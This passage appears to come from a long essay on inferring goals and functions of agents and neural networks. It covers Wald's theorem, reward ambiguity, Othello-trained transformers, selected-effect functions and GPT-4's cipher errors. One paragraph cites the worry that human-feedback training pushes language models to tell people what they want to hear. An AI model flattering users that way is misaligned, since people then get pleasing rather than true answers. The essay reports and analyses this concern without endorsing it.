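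With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions. Wald assumed, roughly, that the sets of states and actions are closed and bounded, and that losses change smoothly. Without such conditions, an admissible rule may not be optimal for any prior. For example, averaging several measurements with bell-shaped noise is an admissible way to estimate an unknown quantity, but it would need a prior spread evenly over an infinite line, whose probabilities can't sum to one. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) restores the link between admissibility and optimality by allowing priors to give some states infinitesimal probabilities.

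If the theorist has fixed the loss and the likelihood, calling the forager optimal for some prior therefore excludes only one of her four rules, which is to eat only spotted mushrooms. That rule would lose to its rival in both states even if poisoning were a hundred times worse. To make it optimal, the theorist has to change which action is better. If the forager collects poisonous mushrooms for a laboratory, for example, leaving a poisonous one is the mistake, and picking only the spotted ones is sensible.

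If the theorist can choose any loss function, no rule is excluded, because a loss that is always zero makes every rule optimal. If the loss may also depend on whether the mushroom has spots, the recipe for the greedy mouse makes whatever rule she follows the only optimal one.

### A looser version of the theorem

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* describes brains and many other systems as if they were inferring the hidden causes of what they sense. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) connect the principle with Wald's theorem. They say that the theorem applies to "any pair of behaviours and preferences" and that some prior always makes the behaviour Bayes-optimal. This omits the requirement of admissibility, and a forager who eats only spotted mushrooms but prefers not to be poisoned is a counterexample.

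Wald's theorem takes the likelihood as given, so her beliefs about what spots indicate are not part of her prior. Counting them as part of it would help defend the statement, since her rule makes sense if she thinks spots are a sign of safety, but it still wouldn't justify every behaviour. For example, if she could leave a mushroom where it is but instead pays someone to take it away, at a loss of 2 whether or not it is poisonous, no belief about mushrooms or spots makes that the best choice.

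Friston and colleagues say that we cannot know whether such a description fits what happens inside a system, because an outsider has no direct access to its internal states. They then mention brain imaging and invasive recording as ways of looking inside. Transfer tests also provide some evidence, without examining the system's internals.

### What gives an explanation content

The simplest way to make claims about goals testable is to restrict the planner and the rewards in advance. Suppose the mouse plans perfectly and its reward depends only on which room it is in. Its policy then implies that the right-hand room is worth at least as much to it as the left. If it had kept crossing to the left, that would have refuted the claim that it prefers the right.

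Some ambiguity remains even then. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions make the same policy optimal, including one that is zero everywhere. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh later divided this ambiguity into two kinds. The first is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which policy is best. The second comes from seeing the agent in too few environments. To remove it, Amin and Singh propose watching the agent act optimally in many environments where the same actions have different consequences.

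For example, suppose the mouse chooses once between two doors. One always leads to bread. The other leads to cheese with probability p and to an empty room otherwise. If the mouse chooses the bread whenever p is below 0.6 and the other door whenever p is above 0.6, then bread is worth 0.6 on a scale where the empty room is worth 0 and cheese is worth 1. No amount of observation in the original box could have revealed this value.

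This remedy assumes that the mouse handles probabilities correctly. If it treats a chance of 0.6 as 0.8, then bread is really worth 0.8 to it, and testing it with more doors of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity therefore remains in any number of environments unless something limits the possible planners. With people, researchers can measure beliefs separately, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did when they asked students how long a typical pharaoh reigned. If someone says how likely she thinks the cheese is, a theorist can no longer explain her choice by assuming any belief he likes.

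Interventions help in another way. If we move the cheese to the left-hand room while the mouse watches, a cheese-seeker should change direction, whereas a mouse that likes the right-hand room, or acts from habit, should not. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, this is one more state that the policy already covers, and a degenerate pair can be fitted to whatever the mouse does there, but only afterwards. A theorist who copied the mouse's behaviour in the original box into a reward function has no grounds for predicting what it will do when the cheese moves. A scientist who wants predictions can therefore reject the degenerate explanations as useless. Someone building a machine to serve people's goals has a harder problem, because two explanations may predict all the same behaviour but have different implications for what would help.

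Looking inside an agent could sometimes show which of several objectives explains its behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money and think her cards are good enough, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites, but both explain her call. If we could read her mental program and found that it calculated the odds from the cards and called when they were good, we would conclude that she wanted the money. To do this, we would need to know which parts of the program represent the cards and which represent Bob's behaviour, which is hard to work out for a brain. Watching her play when she knew Bob's hand would also help, given ordinary assumptions about how people pursue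 money or affection.

When an agent's goals are known, its behaviour can reveal much about its beliefs. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains a recoverable model of its environment. Their proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and unchanging rules, and that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. They recover the model by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose a lever sometimes releases food, and the agent will pull it 100 times. It can aim for food on at most k of the pulls or on more than k, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. If it switches from "more" to "at most" when k reaches about 30, the lever must release food about 30 per cent of the time. The estimate becomes more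 accurate as the agent becomes more reliable and the goals involve longer sequences of actions.

The mouse's single policy gives no such information, and Richens and colleagues also show that an agent competent only at immediate goals need not have a model of this kind. Their theorem shows that someone who knows an agent's whole policy can calculate the environment's probabilities from it. It doesn't show that the model is a separate part inside the agent. It also doesn't solve the problem of inferring goals, because the experimenter supplies the goals and the theorem assumes the agent is competent.

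### Recovering a language model's training reward

Language models are a useful test because their developers know the reward they used. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train a reward model to score text as people would, then adjust the language model to produce text with higher scores. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text, then tried to recover the reward from what the models wrote.

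They took responses to the same prompts from two versions of a model, toxic text from before training and non-toxic text from after. They then looked for a reward function, based on the original model's internal representation of the text, that would score the non-toxic text higher. In a simple demonstration, the models completed sentences of the form "The [person] is [adjective]". The recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic adjectives with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, but its ranking of the sentences agreed only moderately with the true reward (a rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement).

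In the main experiments, the recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with about 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger, although the paper's abstract gives "up to 85%". Joselowitz and colleagues report that this is slightly more accurate than the reward they had used in training. They had therefore not recovered the original reward exactly, since an exact copy would have made the same mistakes.

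Joselowitz and colleagues also built much of the answer into their method by choosing non-toxic text as the examples of success and toxic text as the examples of failure. That choice settled which difference between the two models mattered. It is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and a reasonable one here, because they knew what the training was for. An auditor who suspected that a model had an unknown goal would not know which examples to count as successes and which as failures. In a harder test, the auditor would get all of the model's output, unsorted, and have to identify which of several possible rewards its developers had used.

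## A network trained on Othello and what it is for

Researchers who train a network on the board game Othello know exactly what they rewarded, while an auditor who sees only a language model's output has to guess what its training rewarded. The researchers can also look inside the finished network, but what its internal states are *for* is still open to dispute.

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. The trained network gave legal moves a high probability, even in games that began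 with an opening they had left out of its training. Predicting legal moves is hard without keeping track of the board, because a disc may have changed colour several times since a player put it down.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how Li and colleagues looked for the board inside the network. They trained a *probe*, a small separate program that classifies each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. It was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. This accuracy alone doesn't show that the network uses a board, because the activity might preserve only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activity directly, as if a black disc had been white, and the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board.

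### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Most people would say it is for pumping and the noise is a by-product, even though doctors find the noise useful. In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make a noise. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea into theories based on natural selection. A *selected-effect function* is the past effect that explains why a trait was selected or retained. A heart that has stopped is still for pumping, because earlier hearts were selected for pumping. The account can therefore distinguish a malfunction from a mere difference.

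Robert Cummins's rival account defines a part's function as its present causal role, meaning what it contributes to some ability of the larger system, regardless of its history. The heart's function is to pump if we are explaining how blood circulates, but the noise it makes also has a function if we are explaining how a doctor diagnoses a faulty valve.

When Li and colleagues changed the board encoded in the network, the predicted moves changed, so the encoding contributes to the network's ability to predict legal moves. On Cummins's account, that is nearly enough to establish what the encoding is for. This fits the descriptive reading of a computational theory. On the selected-effect account, we also need to know why training produced the encoding.

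### Squares that make no difference to the next move

At any point in a game of Othello, many squares don't affect which moves are legal. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, asked why a network trained only to predict the next move would encode those squares. They call a square useful at a given turn if switching the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. A network could predict the next move perfectly without encoding the colour of the disc on a useless square.

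Training works by calculating a *gradient*, which gives, for each of the network's weights, how much its prediction error would change if that weight were slightly larger. The training procedure then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. A transformer computes an internal state for each move in the list, and it can draw on earlier states when it processes later moves. It uses the same weights throughout. Suppose the network has just processed move 20. It might come to encode the owner of square D3 for any of these reasons:

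- Knowing who owns D3 helps it predict move 21. Rofin and colleagues call this *direct* learning.
- Knowing who owns D3 will help with a later move, and the network can look back at its state for move 20 to find out. They call this *pre-caching*.
- The network needs to know who owns D3 at some other point in the game, and it learns weights that work this out. Because it uses the same weights at every move, they also work out D3 at move 20. They call this *circuit sharing*.

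They separated these influences by blocking the training signal at one internal state and calculating which part of the gradient disappeared. The part that disappeared from the next prediction was direct, the part that disappeared from later predictions was pre-cached, and the rest was shared. The three parts add up exactly to the whole gradient.

They then measured how much each part had contributed to the encoding. They trained the network once and fitted their probes to the result. Then they trained it again from the same starting weights, with the same games in the same order. At each step they calculated

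mismatch = ½ × (probe's reading in the unfinished network − its reading in the finished one)²

If the probe reads 0.2 for D3 partway through training and 1 in the finished network, the mismatch is 0.32. A step that raises the reading to 0.3 reduces the mismatch to about 0.25. Rofin and colleagues calculated how much each part of the gradient pushed the mismatch down and added up the results over the whole of training. These are their 95 per cent confidence intervals, where a positive number means that the signal helped to produce the encoding:

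| Source of the training signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct signal helped with useful squares but had no clear effect on useless ones, which the network learned from the other two signals. Probes also read the useful squares more accurately than the useless ones in every layer. This helps explain why Keyon Vafa and colleagues had found that such networks represent the board unreliably, especially when different boards allow the same moves. The explanation would have failed if the direct signal had contributed equally to both kinds of square.

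The Othello result comes from a single trained network, so the intervals can't reflect differences between training runs. To save computing time, Rofin and colleagues measured only the 16 central squares, at every fourth move. They ran a cleaner test on more networks using a simpler task, in which a network saw ten random symbols and then ten more drawn from whichever symbols had been most common. Keeping track of the most common symbol is useless during the first half, but ordinary networks did it. When they prevented pre-caching and used separate weights for the two halves, probes recovered the most common symbol much less well. Restoring either pre-caching or shared weights improved recovery.

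Pre-caching gives the encoding of a currently useless square an ordinary selected-effect function. Training strengthened the encoding because it improved later predictions, so it is for those predictions, as a squirrel's buried nuts are for the winter. Circuit sharing is harder to classify. The encoding of D3 at move 20 could be a by-product, like men's nipples, which exist because women need them and both sexes develop in much the same way. Few people would say that a man's nipples are for feeding babies. The encoding could also be like a smoke alarm in a house that never catches fire, which is still for detecting fires. The smoke alarm seems the closer comparison. The network computes its internal states afresh in every game, and only its weights survive from one training step to the next. If the function belongs to the weights that track D3, they have it at every move, including those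 where nothing depends on D3.

### Does training select anything?

All of this assumes that training can give a network selected-effect functions. Processes other than natural selection might also produce such functions. People have been reading for only a few thousand years, too short a time for evolution to have built parts of the brain for it, yet some structures in a reader's brain seem to be for reading. The philosopher Justin Garson argued that selection also takes place within a single brain. Synapses, the connections between neurons, compete, and only some last. If a synapse outlasts its rivals because it helps someone recognise letters, then helping to recognise letters is its function. Garson distinguished this from neural construction, in which a structure forms without such competition.

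Gradient descent, the training procedure described above, looks more like construction, because it adjusts one set of weights and has no population of variants to sort. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless compare it to natural selection, because weight configurations that reduce the error are more likely to survive. To the objection that mutations are random while training changes the weights in a particular direction, they reply that both processes still define what counts as success and failure. That is a good answer to the objection about randomness, but it doesn't address the lack of a population.

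Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare the weights of a learner's responses to the numbers of animals in a population. Suppose a learner has two responses, A and B, each with a weight of 1, so it picks each half of the time. If it tries A and succeeds, A's weight rises to 2, and the learner then picks A two thirds of the time. Similarly, if a population has one A-type and one B-type animal and the A-type has one offspring, two thirds of the population is then A-type. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that the similarity between reinforcement learning and evolution is more than superficial.

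But this kind of match is easy to find. The forager who noticed white spots on her mushroom raised her probability of poison from 0.1 to 0.31. A group that made up a tenth of a population would grow to the same share if its survival rate were 0.8 and everyone else's were 0.2. Yet her two hypotheses are not organisms that live or die. The Othello network doesn't even learn by trial and error, since each training step corrects the probabilities of all the possible moves at once.

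A better argument for functions is that the gradient measures how slightly different networks would perform compared with the present one, although nobody builds them. Suppose an engineer did build them, making a thousand altered copies at each step, testing them all and keeping the best. The copies would compete, so even a strict selected-effect theorist should allow that the resulting board encoding can have a function. If the engineer found the same improvement by calculating a gradient instead, the theorist would have to deny that the encoding can have a function. But the engineer would only have avoided a thousand tests, which seems a poor reason for the encoding to lose its function.

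The strict theorist can answer that the population requirement excludes cases like pebbles on a beach. Soft pebbles wear away and hard ones last, so hardness explains why the remaining pebbles are there, but hardness isn't what they are for. Anyone who drops the requirement of competition needs another way to exclude such cases.

Nicholas Shea, another philosopher of mind, holds that learning from feedback can establish what a system's behaviour is supposed to achieve, as can natural selection and contributing to the system's own survival. Training adjusts the Othello network's weights according to how they affect its predictions, and nothing comparable happens to a pebble. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, similarly hold that learning may be enough without selection. They add that developers make many choices in designing a system, so AI systems undergo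 at least as much selection as other artefacts. But choosing the best of several finished networks can give the board encoding a function only if the networks differ in how well they encode the board.

### The same weights by accident

A network the size of Rofin and colleagues' has nearly five million weights. Suppose someone types numbers at random and happens to produce exactly the weights of the trained network. The two networks then make the same predictions, and a probe finds the same board in both. Their internal states have the same functions on Cummins's account, but on the selected-effect account only the trained network's states have functions, because no effect of the typed network's states explains why it has them. Donald Davidson raised a similar puzzle in 1987 about a replica of himself that lightning creates by chance in a swamp.

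Suppose that a fault changes the same weight in both networks, and both begin to misidentify the owner of D3. The selected-effect theorist can say that the trained network is malfunctioning, while the typed one is just computing a different function than before. A faulty cash register raised the same issue, except that the standard here comes from history rather than from an owner's purpose.

Many people find it implausible that one of two identical machines could have functions while the other has none. The theorist can reply that a function is supposed to explain why something is there, and for the typed network the only explanation is luck. The difference needn't last, because on a liberal account the typed network's states start to acquire a function if someone keeps it because it predicts legal moves. A copy of the trained network has functions from the start, since it has its weights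 because of what they did in the original.

A researcher needs only the weights and the list of moves to work out what either network will predict next, but the network's history matters when she wants to call a prediction a mistake.

### What is a language model for?

Language models also learn by predicting what comes next, but people use them to find out about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, predicting the next word or part of a word, from *ultimate* functions it fulfils by doing so, such as describing the world correctly. They suggest that even the first stage of training, on text alone, could produce an ultimate function in a limited domain. Their example is the Othello network, for which learning the rules is plausibly the most efficient way to reduce error. Goldstein and Levinstein apply the same reasoning more widely. A model predicting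 the next word of a physics textbook would benefit from some grasp of physics, so training on prediction can favour states that track the world.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that training on text alone can give a model functions directed at the world. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. A model trained on it would presumably also learn to predict well, even though its states would have no world to track.

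The Othello network is close to this example. A program generated Rofin and colleagues' games by choosing legal moves at random, so nobody placed a disc, and the only board was in the program's memory. The network would have formed the same states if the lists of moves had been meaningless strings with the same regularities. It encodes a hidden structure that helps to generate its data. In ordinary text, that structure might be a fact about Poland or about how people write about Poland, and a network's success at prediction doesn't show which of these it encodes.

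Most developers then train their models with human feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training is the clearest case of a language model acquiring functions that involve the world, because raters rank answers partly by whether they are true. More tentatively, they suggest that in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its input without changes to its weights, can provide such a function for the length of a conversation.

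Grzankowski and colleagues explain the change with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds to make it a better toy, so now it is a toy. WD-40 was designed to drive water out of machinery, and many people use it as a lubricant. There is little evidence that its makers have changed the basic product for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer. A product's function changes when it is further optimised for a new use, not merely when people use it that way. Since developers adjust language models to answer questions and give advice, these models are more than next-word predictors.

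Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage of training could make the difference. GPT-3 was already impressive without human feedback, and it outperformed earlier models that had been given extra training for particular tasks. This suggests that most of a model's abilities come from the first stage, but the stage that gives a model its abilities needn't be the one that gives it its function. When Play-Doh went from wallpaper cleaner to toy, adding colours was a small change to the product. Grindrod's objection is stronger against claims about particular internal states. If the first stage built the states that link countries to capitals, and feedback from raters never affected them, it is hard to see how that feedback could have changed what they are for. Splitting the gradient could help to settle this, but Rofin and colleagues' method requires training a model twice, which is too expensive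 for a large one.

### Predicting text, tracking the world and pleasing the rater

The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, shows why it matters which task we attribute to a model. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news has hardly spread. A model that completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" has predicted the text correctly but given a false answer. For Williams, this counts as a success if the model has only learned to predict text, but may count as a failure if it has also learned from human feedback, because that training penalised false answers for being false.

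Pleasing the rater is a third possible task. Suppose the rater hasn't heard about Kraków either, and compare that case with one in which a model has to continue an essay by a pupil who is bad at geography:

| Situation | Best answer for predicting the text | Best answer for tracking the world | Best answer for pleasing the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland has just moved its capital, and few people know | Warsaw | Kraków | Warsaw |
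| The pupil's essay says "The capital of Australia is" | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra |

(The second row assumes that the rater knows the capital of Australia and wants a correct answer.)

In most of a model's training, all three tasks call for the same answer, so we can't use its record of success to tell them apart. The same problem arises with frogs and toads, which snap at small, dark, moving things that are usually flies. Neander holds that a toad's visual states represent something small, dark and moving. Shea describes the frog's task as catching flies, or food, because that is what kept the habit going.

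Applying Shea's reasoning to human feedback creates a problem for the view that this feedback gives models the task of telling the truth. Food kept the frogs alive, but a model's weights change in response to approval, usually through a reward model. Truth affects the weights only when it affects the ratings. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the worry that training pushes models "to tell people what they want to hear". A defender of the view can reply that developers choose raters and write their instructions with accuracy in mind, and may change either if the raters reward falsehoods. In that case, truth partly explains why the rewarded answers survive, and how much it explains depends on how often the developers check.

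Even if we knew the task of the whole model, we wouldn't know what each internal state tracks. A model could use the real capitals as a step towards predicting a careless pupil's essay, or it could answer a factual question from patterns in text. Williams proposes an experiment to tell these apart. Researchers would alter a model's internal states to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and separately alter them to match how often the names occur together. Australia may well occur more often with Sydney than with Canberra, so the two changes would differ. The change that improved performance more would show which relation the model relies on.

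A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to this. They found directions in two models' internal activity that corresponded to latitude and longitude. Pushing the activity away from a city's true position made the models much worse at naming the city's country. But they didn't test a rival structure based on word frequencies. Williams adds that they scored the answers for truth, when they should have scored them as text predictions, because the models had learned only to predict text.

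### Functions and optimality

A heart is for pumping blood even if a better pump is possible, because a selected-effect function requires only that the effect helps explain why the thing is there. So Anderson could doubt that evolution optimises without doubting that hearts have a function.

For the Othello network, we can calculate the optimum separately. If Rofin and colleagues' program chooses at random from ten legal moves, the best prediction gives each of them a probability of 0.1. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next move, so the lowest expected loss here is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. A network that gives each legal move 0.099 and spreads the remaining 0.01 over illegal ones has a loss of about 2.31. The researchers fixed the loss function and the source of the games before training, so they could not choose a standard afterwards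 that would make the network look optimal.

This standard applies only to the network's output. The typed network meets it exactly as well as the trained one, although the typed network's states have no function on the selected-effect account. In the trained network, the encoding of useless squares can have a function even though it is less accurate than the encoding of useful ones and a network could predict the next move as well as possible without it. Showing that a network predicts optimally therefore does not show what its internal states are for.

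We also can't derive optimal behaviour from a state's function alone. Knowing that a state is for tracking the board doesn't tell us whether it is worse to get one square completely wrong or to be slightly unsure of several. That depends on a loss function. The training objective provides one for the network's predictions, which is why researchers can predict some of a language model's errors from the next-word task, whether or not the model has a goal of its own.

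## GPT-4's errors on ciphers, predicted from its training task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used the next-word task to predict where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would make mistakes. It applied Anderson's rational analysis to the models' goal, environment and limits. Biologists reason in a similar way about Clark's nutcracker. Because this bird buries thousands of seeds a year, they expect it to have a good memory for places, and it does better on spatial memory tests than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on buried food.

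| Anderson's factor | Counterpart in machine learning | For GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Training task | Predict the next word |
| Environment | Training data | Text from the internet |
| Limits on computation | Architecture | A transformer |

The goal is easier to establish for GPT-4 than for human memory, because GPT-4's developers chose it. The environment is harder to establish because OpenAI has not published the training data, so McCoy and colleagues counted how often things occur in C4, a large public collection of web text, much as Anderson and Schooler had counted words in headlines.

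### Why likely text should win

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which people use on web forums to hide spoilers, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". Each coded message has only one correct decoding, so someone who knows the rule has no reason to consider how likely the decoded sentence is.

McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to explain why a language model might be affected by this anyway:

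P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The input is the coded message and the output is a possible decoding. The prior, P(output), is the probability of the decoded sentence occurring in text. The likelihood, P(input | output), is the probability that encoding this sentence would give the coded message. If the model has learned the cipher perfectly, the likelihood is 1 for the correct decoding and 0 for all others, so the prior makes no difference. If it has learned the cipher imperfectly, several decodings have nonzero likelihood, and the prior can determine which is most probable.

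Suppose the correct decoding is "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" The model gives the encoded sentence a likelihood of 0.9 if the last word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as probable at the end of this sentence. Multiplying the likelihoods by these relative priors gives 0.9 for "owl" and 10 for "own", which makes "own" about 11 times as probable. With a better grasp of the cipher, the likelihood for "own" might fall to 0.0001, and "owl" would be 9 times as probable. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did answer "own" when asked to decode this sentence. An imperfect grasp of the cipher gives the prior more influence, as low contrast did in the account of perceived speed.

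McCoy and colleagues adopt the as-if interpretation, place their analysis at Marr's computational level, and make three predictions. Models should be more accurate when the correct answer is likely text. They should also do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, because they estimate the likelihood less well from fewer examples. The probability of the *input* should matter less than that of the answer, because it affects accuracy only when a task depends on having seen that particular input before.

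### What GPT-4 got wrong

McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled most of the words to make a third, even less likely set. They disguised sentences from all three sets with a cipher or another simple rule, and the models had to recover the originals. In another task, the models had to form a word from the first letters of seven other words, and the answers ranged from common words to rare ones.

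| Task | GPT-4's accuracy, most probable answers | GPT-4's accuracy, least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin back into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Form a word from first letters | 76% | 67% |

To test the effect of task frequency, they compared common tasks with rare variants:

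| Common task | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare variant | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of some words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Put a sentence into Pig Latin, which adds "-ay" to words | 39% | Use an invented version that adds "-uv" | 13% |

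Reverse order does not seem to be harder in itself, since GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending and descending order (82 and 80 per cent), two orders that web text mentions about equally often. Difficulty cannot explain the cipher results either. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar made famous, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2.

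One cipher result does not fit the prediction. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may differ from C4. They may be right, but they are changing their description of the environment after seeing the behaviour, and outsiders cannot check the new description against the actual training data.

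The content of the mistakes is better evidence for the theory than the accuracy figures. Many things could make unlikely sentences harder to decode, but the theory also predicts which wrong answers a model will give. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one, then encoded the result. Both models restored the plausible word more often than they gave the correct one. For example, GPT-4 replaced "beige" with "big" in "a very beige responsibility". When the cipher used a shift of 10, which GPT-4 could hardly decode, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

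Some mistakes instead produced a rarer word than the correct one. GPT-4 once decoded "decision" as "decryption", which is much rarer. McCoy and colleagues think the instructions made words related to ciphers more likely by mentioning ciphers. This is reasonable behavior for a next-word predictor, but the simple equation would not have predicted it because its prior ignores the instructions.

In a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, encoding and decoding are the same function, because two shifts of 13 make 26, the length of the alphabet. Yet GPT-4 decoded ordinary sentences correctly 51 per cent of the time and encoded them correctly only 21 per cent of the time. Decoding turns gibberish into likely text, and encoding does the reverse. A theorist who described GPT-4 as simply shifting letters by 13 places would have no reason to expect this difference.

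### Best by one standard and wrong by another

"Own" is the wrong decoding, but it is the best guess for a predictor that can't decode the cipher reliably, because people almost never write "the bridge of their owl." Guessing the likelier word would usually be right for the messages people really send, but McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose messages for which it is wrong.

This reverses the usual order of argument in the dispute over rationality. Oaksford and Chater started from people's apparent mistakes and looked for a norm that made them sensible. Nobody disputes the correct decoding of a cipher, however. OpenAI had also fixed the norm for prediction during training, so McCoy and colleagues could not choose one to suit GPT-4's mistakes. The theory would have failed if GPT-4 had been equally accurate on likely and unlikely sentences, or if its wrong answers had been no more probable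 than the right ones.

However, next-word prediction alone does not favour the mistake. When a web page gives a coded message followed by its solution, the next words are the solution, so a perfect predictor would write "owl". GPT-4 makes the error because it combines this training goal with a limited ability to learn the cipher. McCoy and colleagues therefore describe their approach as closer to resource-rational analysis than to Anderson's original method. They did not measure the limit separately, so they could predict that accuracy would fall for unlikely sentences, but not that it would fall to 13 per cent.

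The researchers also looked for tasks on which the models would fail, because they could not test whether unlikely text led to more mistakes if the models made none. This is a fair way to test a comparison, but the resulting figures don't show how often GPT-4 made mistakes in ordinary use.

Bowers and Davis had asked for Bayesian analyses that predict something other approaches miss, and this study partly provides one. An engineer testing a model on ciphers would probably encode ordinary sentences and see only the 51 per cent accuracy.

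*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Across five tasks, the probability of the answer reliably affected the performance of all five models, with two exceptions. Gemini 1.0 never decoded a cipher correctly, and Claude 3 formed rare words from first letters about as well as common ones. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests it had learned a more general method, but it still did especially well with a shift of 13.

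### Tokens, memorised words and other objectives

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, so a task involving single letters might be hard for them whatever the answer is. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on spelling 1,000 words, each a single token, and both scored over 99 per cent. They concede that spelling may still be harder for the models to use than it would be if they received text letter by letter.

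Tokenization could therefore help to explain why ciphers are hard. But it is a poor explanation for the gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely answers, because the gap also appears in tasks that leave every word intact. Reversing a list or moving "the" back one place doesn't require any information about spelling, yet GPT-4's accuracy at moving articles fell from 83 per cent when the answer was likely to 2 per cent when it was unlikely.

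Another possibility is that GPT-4 had memorised the coded forms of common words without learning to shift letters. The encoding results seem to fit this explanation. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21 per cent of the ordinary sentences, 10 per cent of those with unusual words and 11 per cent of the shuffled ones. Accuracy halved when the words changed but did not fall further when only their order changed. However, memorised codes cannot explain the results for reversing lists, because that task involves no code.

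Explaining the better results on common tasks hardly requires an analysis of what is optimal. Almost any learner improves with practice, and people also do better on tasks they have trained on than on similar new ones. The effect of the answer's probability is more distinctive, but it does not show that predicting the *next* word is responsible. In the published version, McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that models the distribution of text would probably show the same effect. A network trained to fill in missing words mid-sentence, for example, might make the same mistakes.

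### Later training and newer models

After learning next-word prediction, these models were also trained on human preferences. McCoy and colleagues left this later stage out of their analysis, reasoning that next-word prediction takes up much more of the training and so probably has more influence. That is a conjecture, and the length of a stage is weak evidence of its influence. The later stage might reduce the errors, because raters prefer correct answers, or increase them, if raters who don't check the cipher prefer a fluent sentence to an odd one. Comparing the same model before and after the later stage would help separate these effects.

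In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers tested a preview of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a hidden chain of reasoning before answering. The model decoded 92 per cent of the most probable messages and 47 per cent of the least probable. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

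With o1, the gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it returned when the tasks were harder. o1 sorted words about equally well in alphabetical and reverse order, but did better in alphabetical order when all the words began with "i". It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was likely text, but did worse with 12 when the answer was unlikely text.

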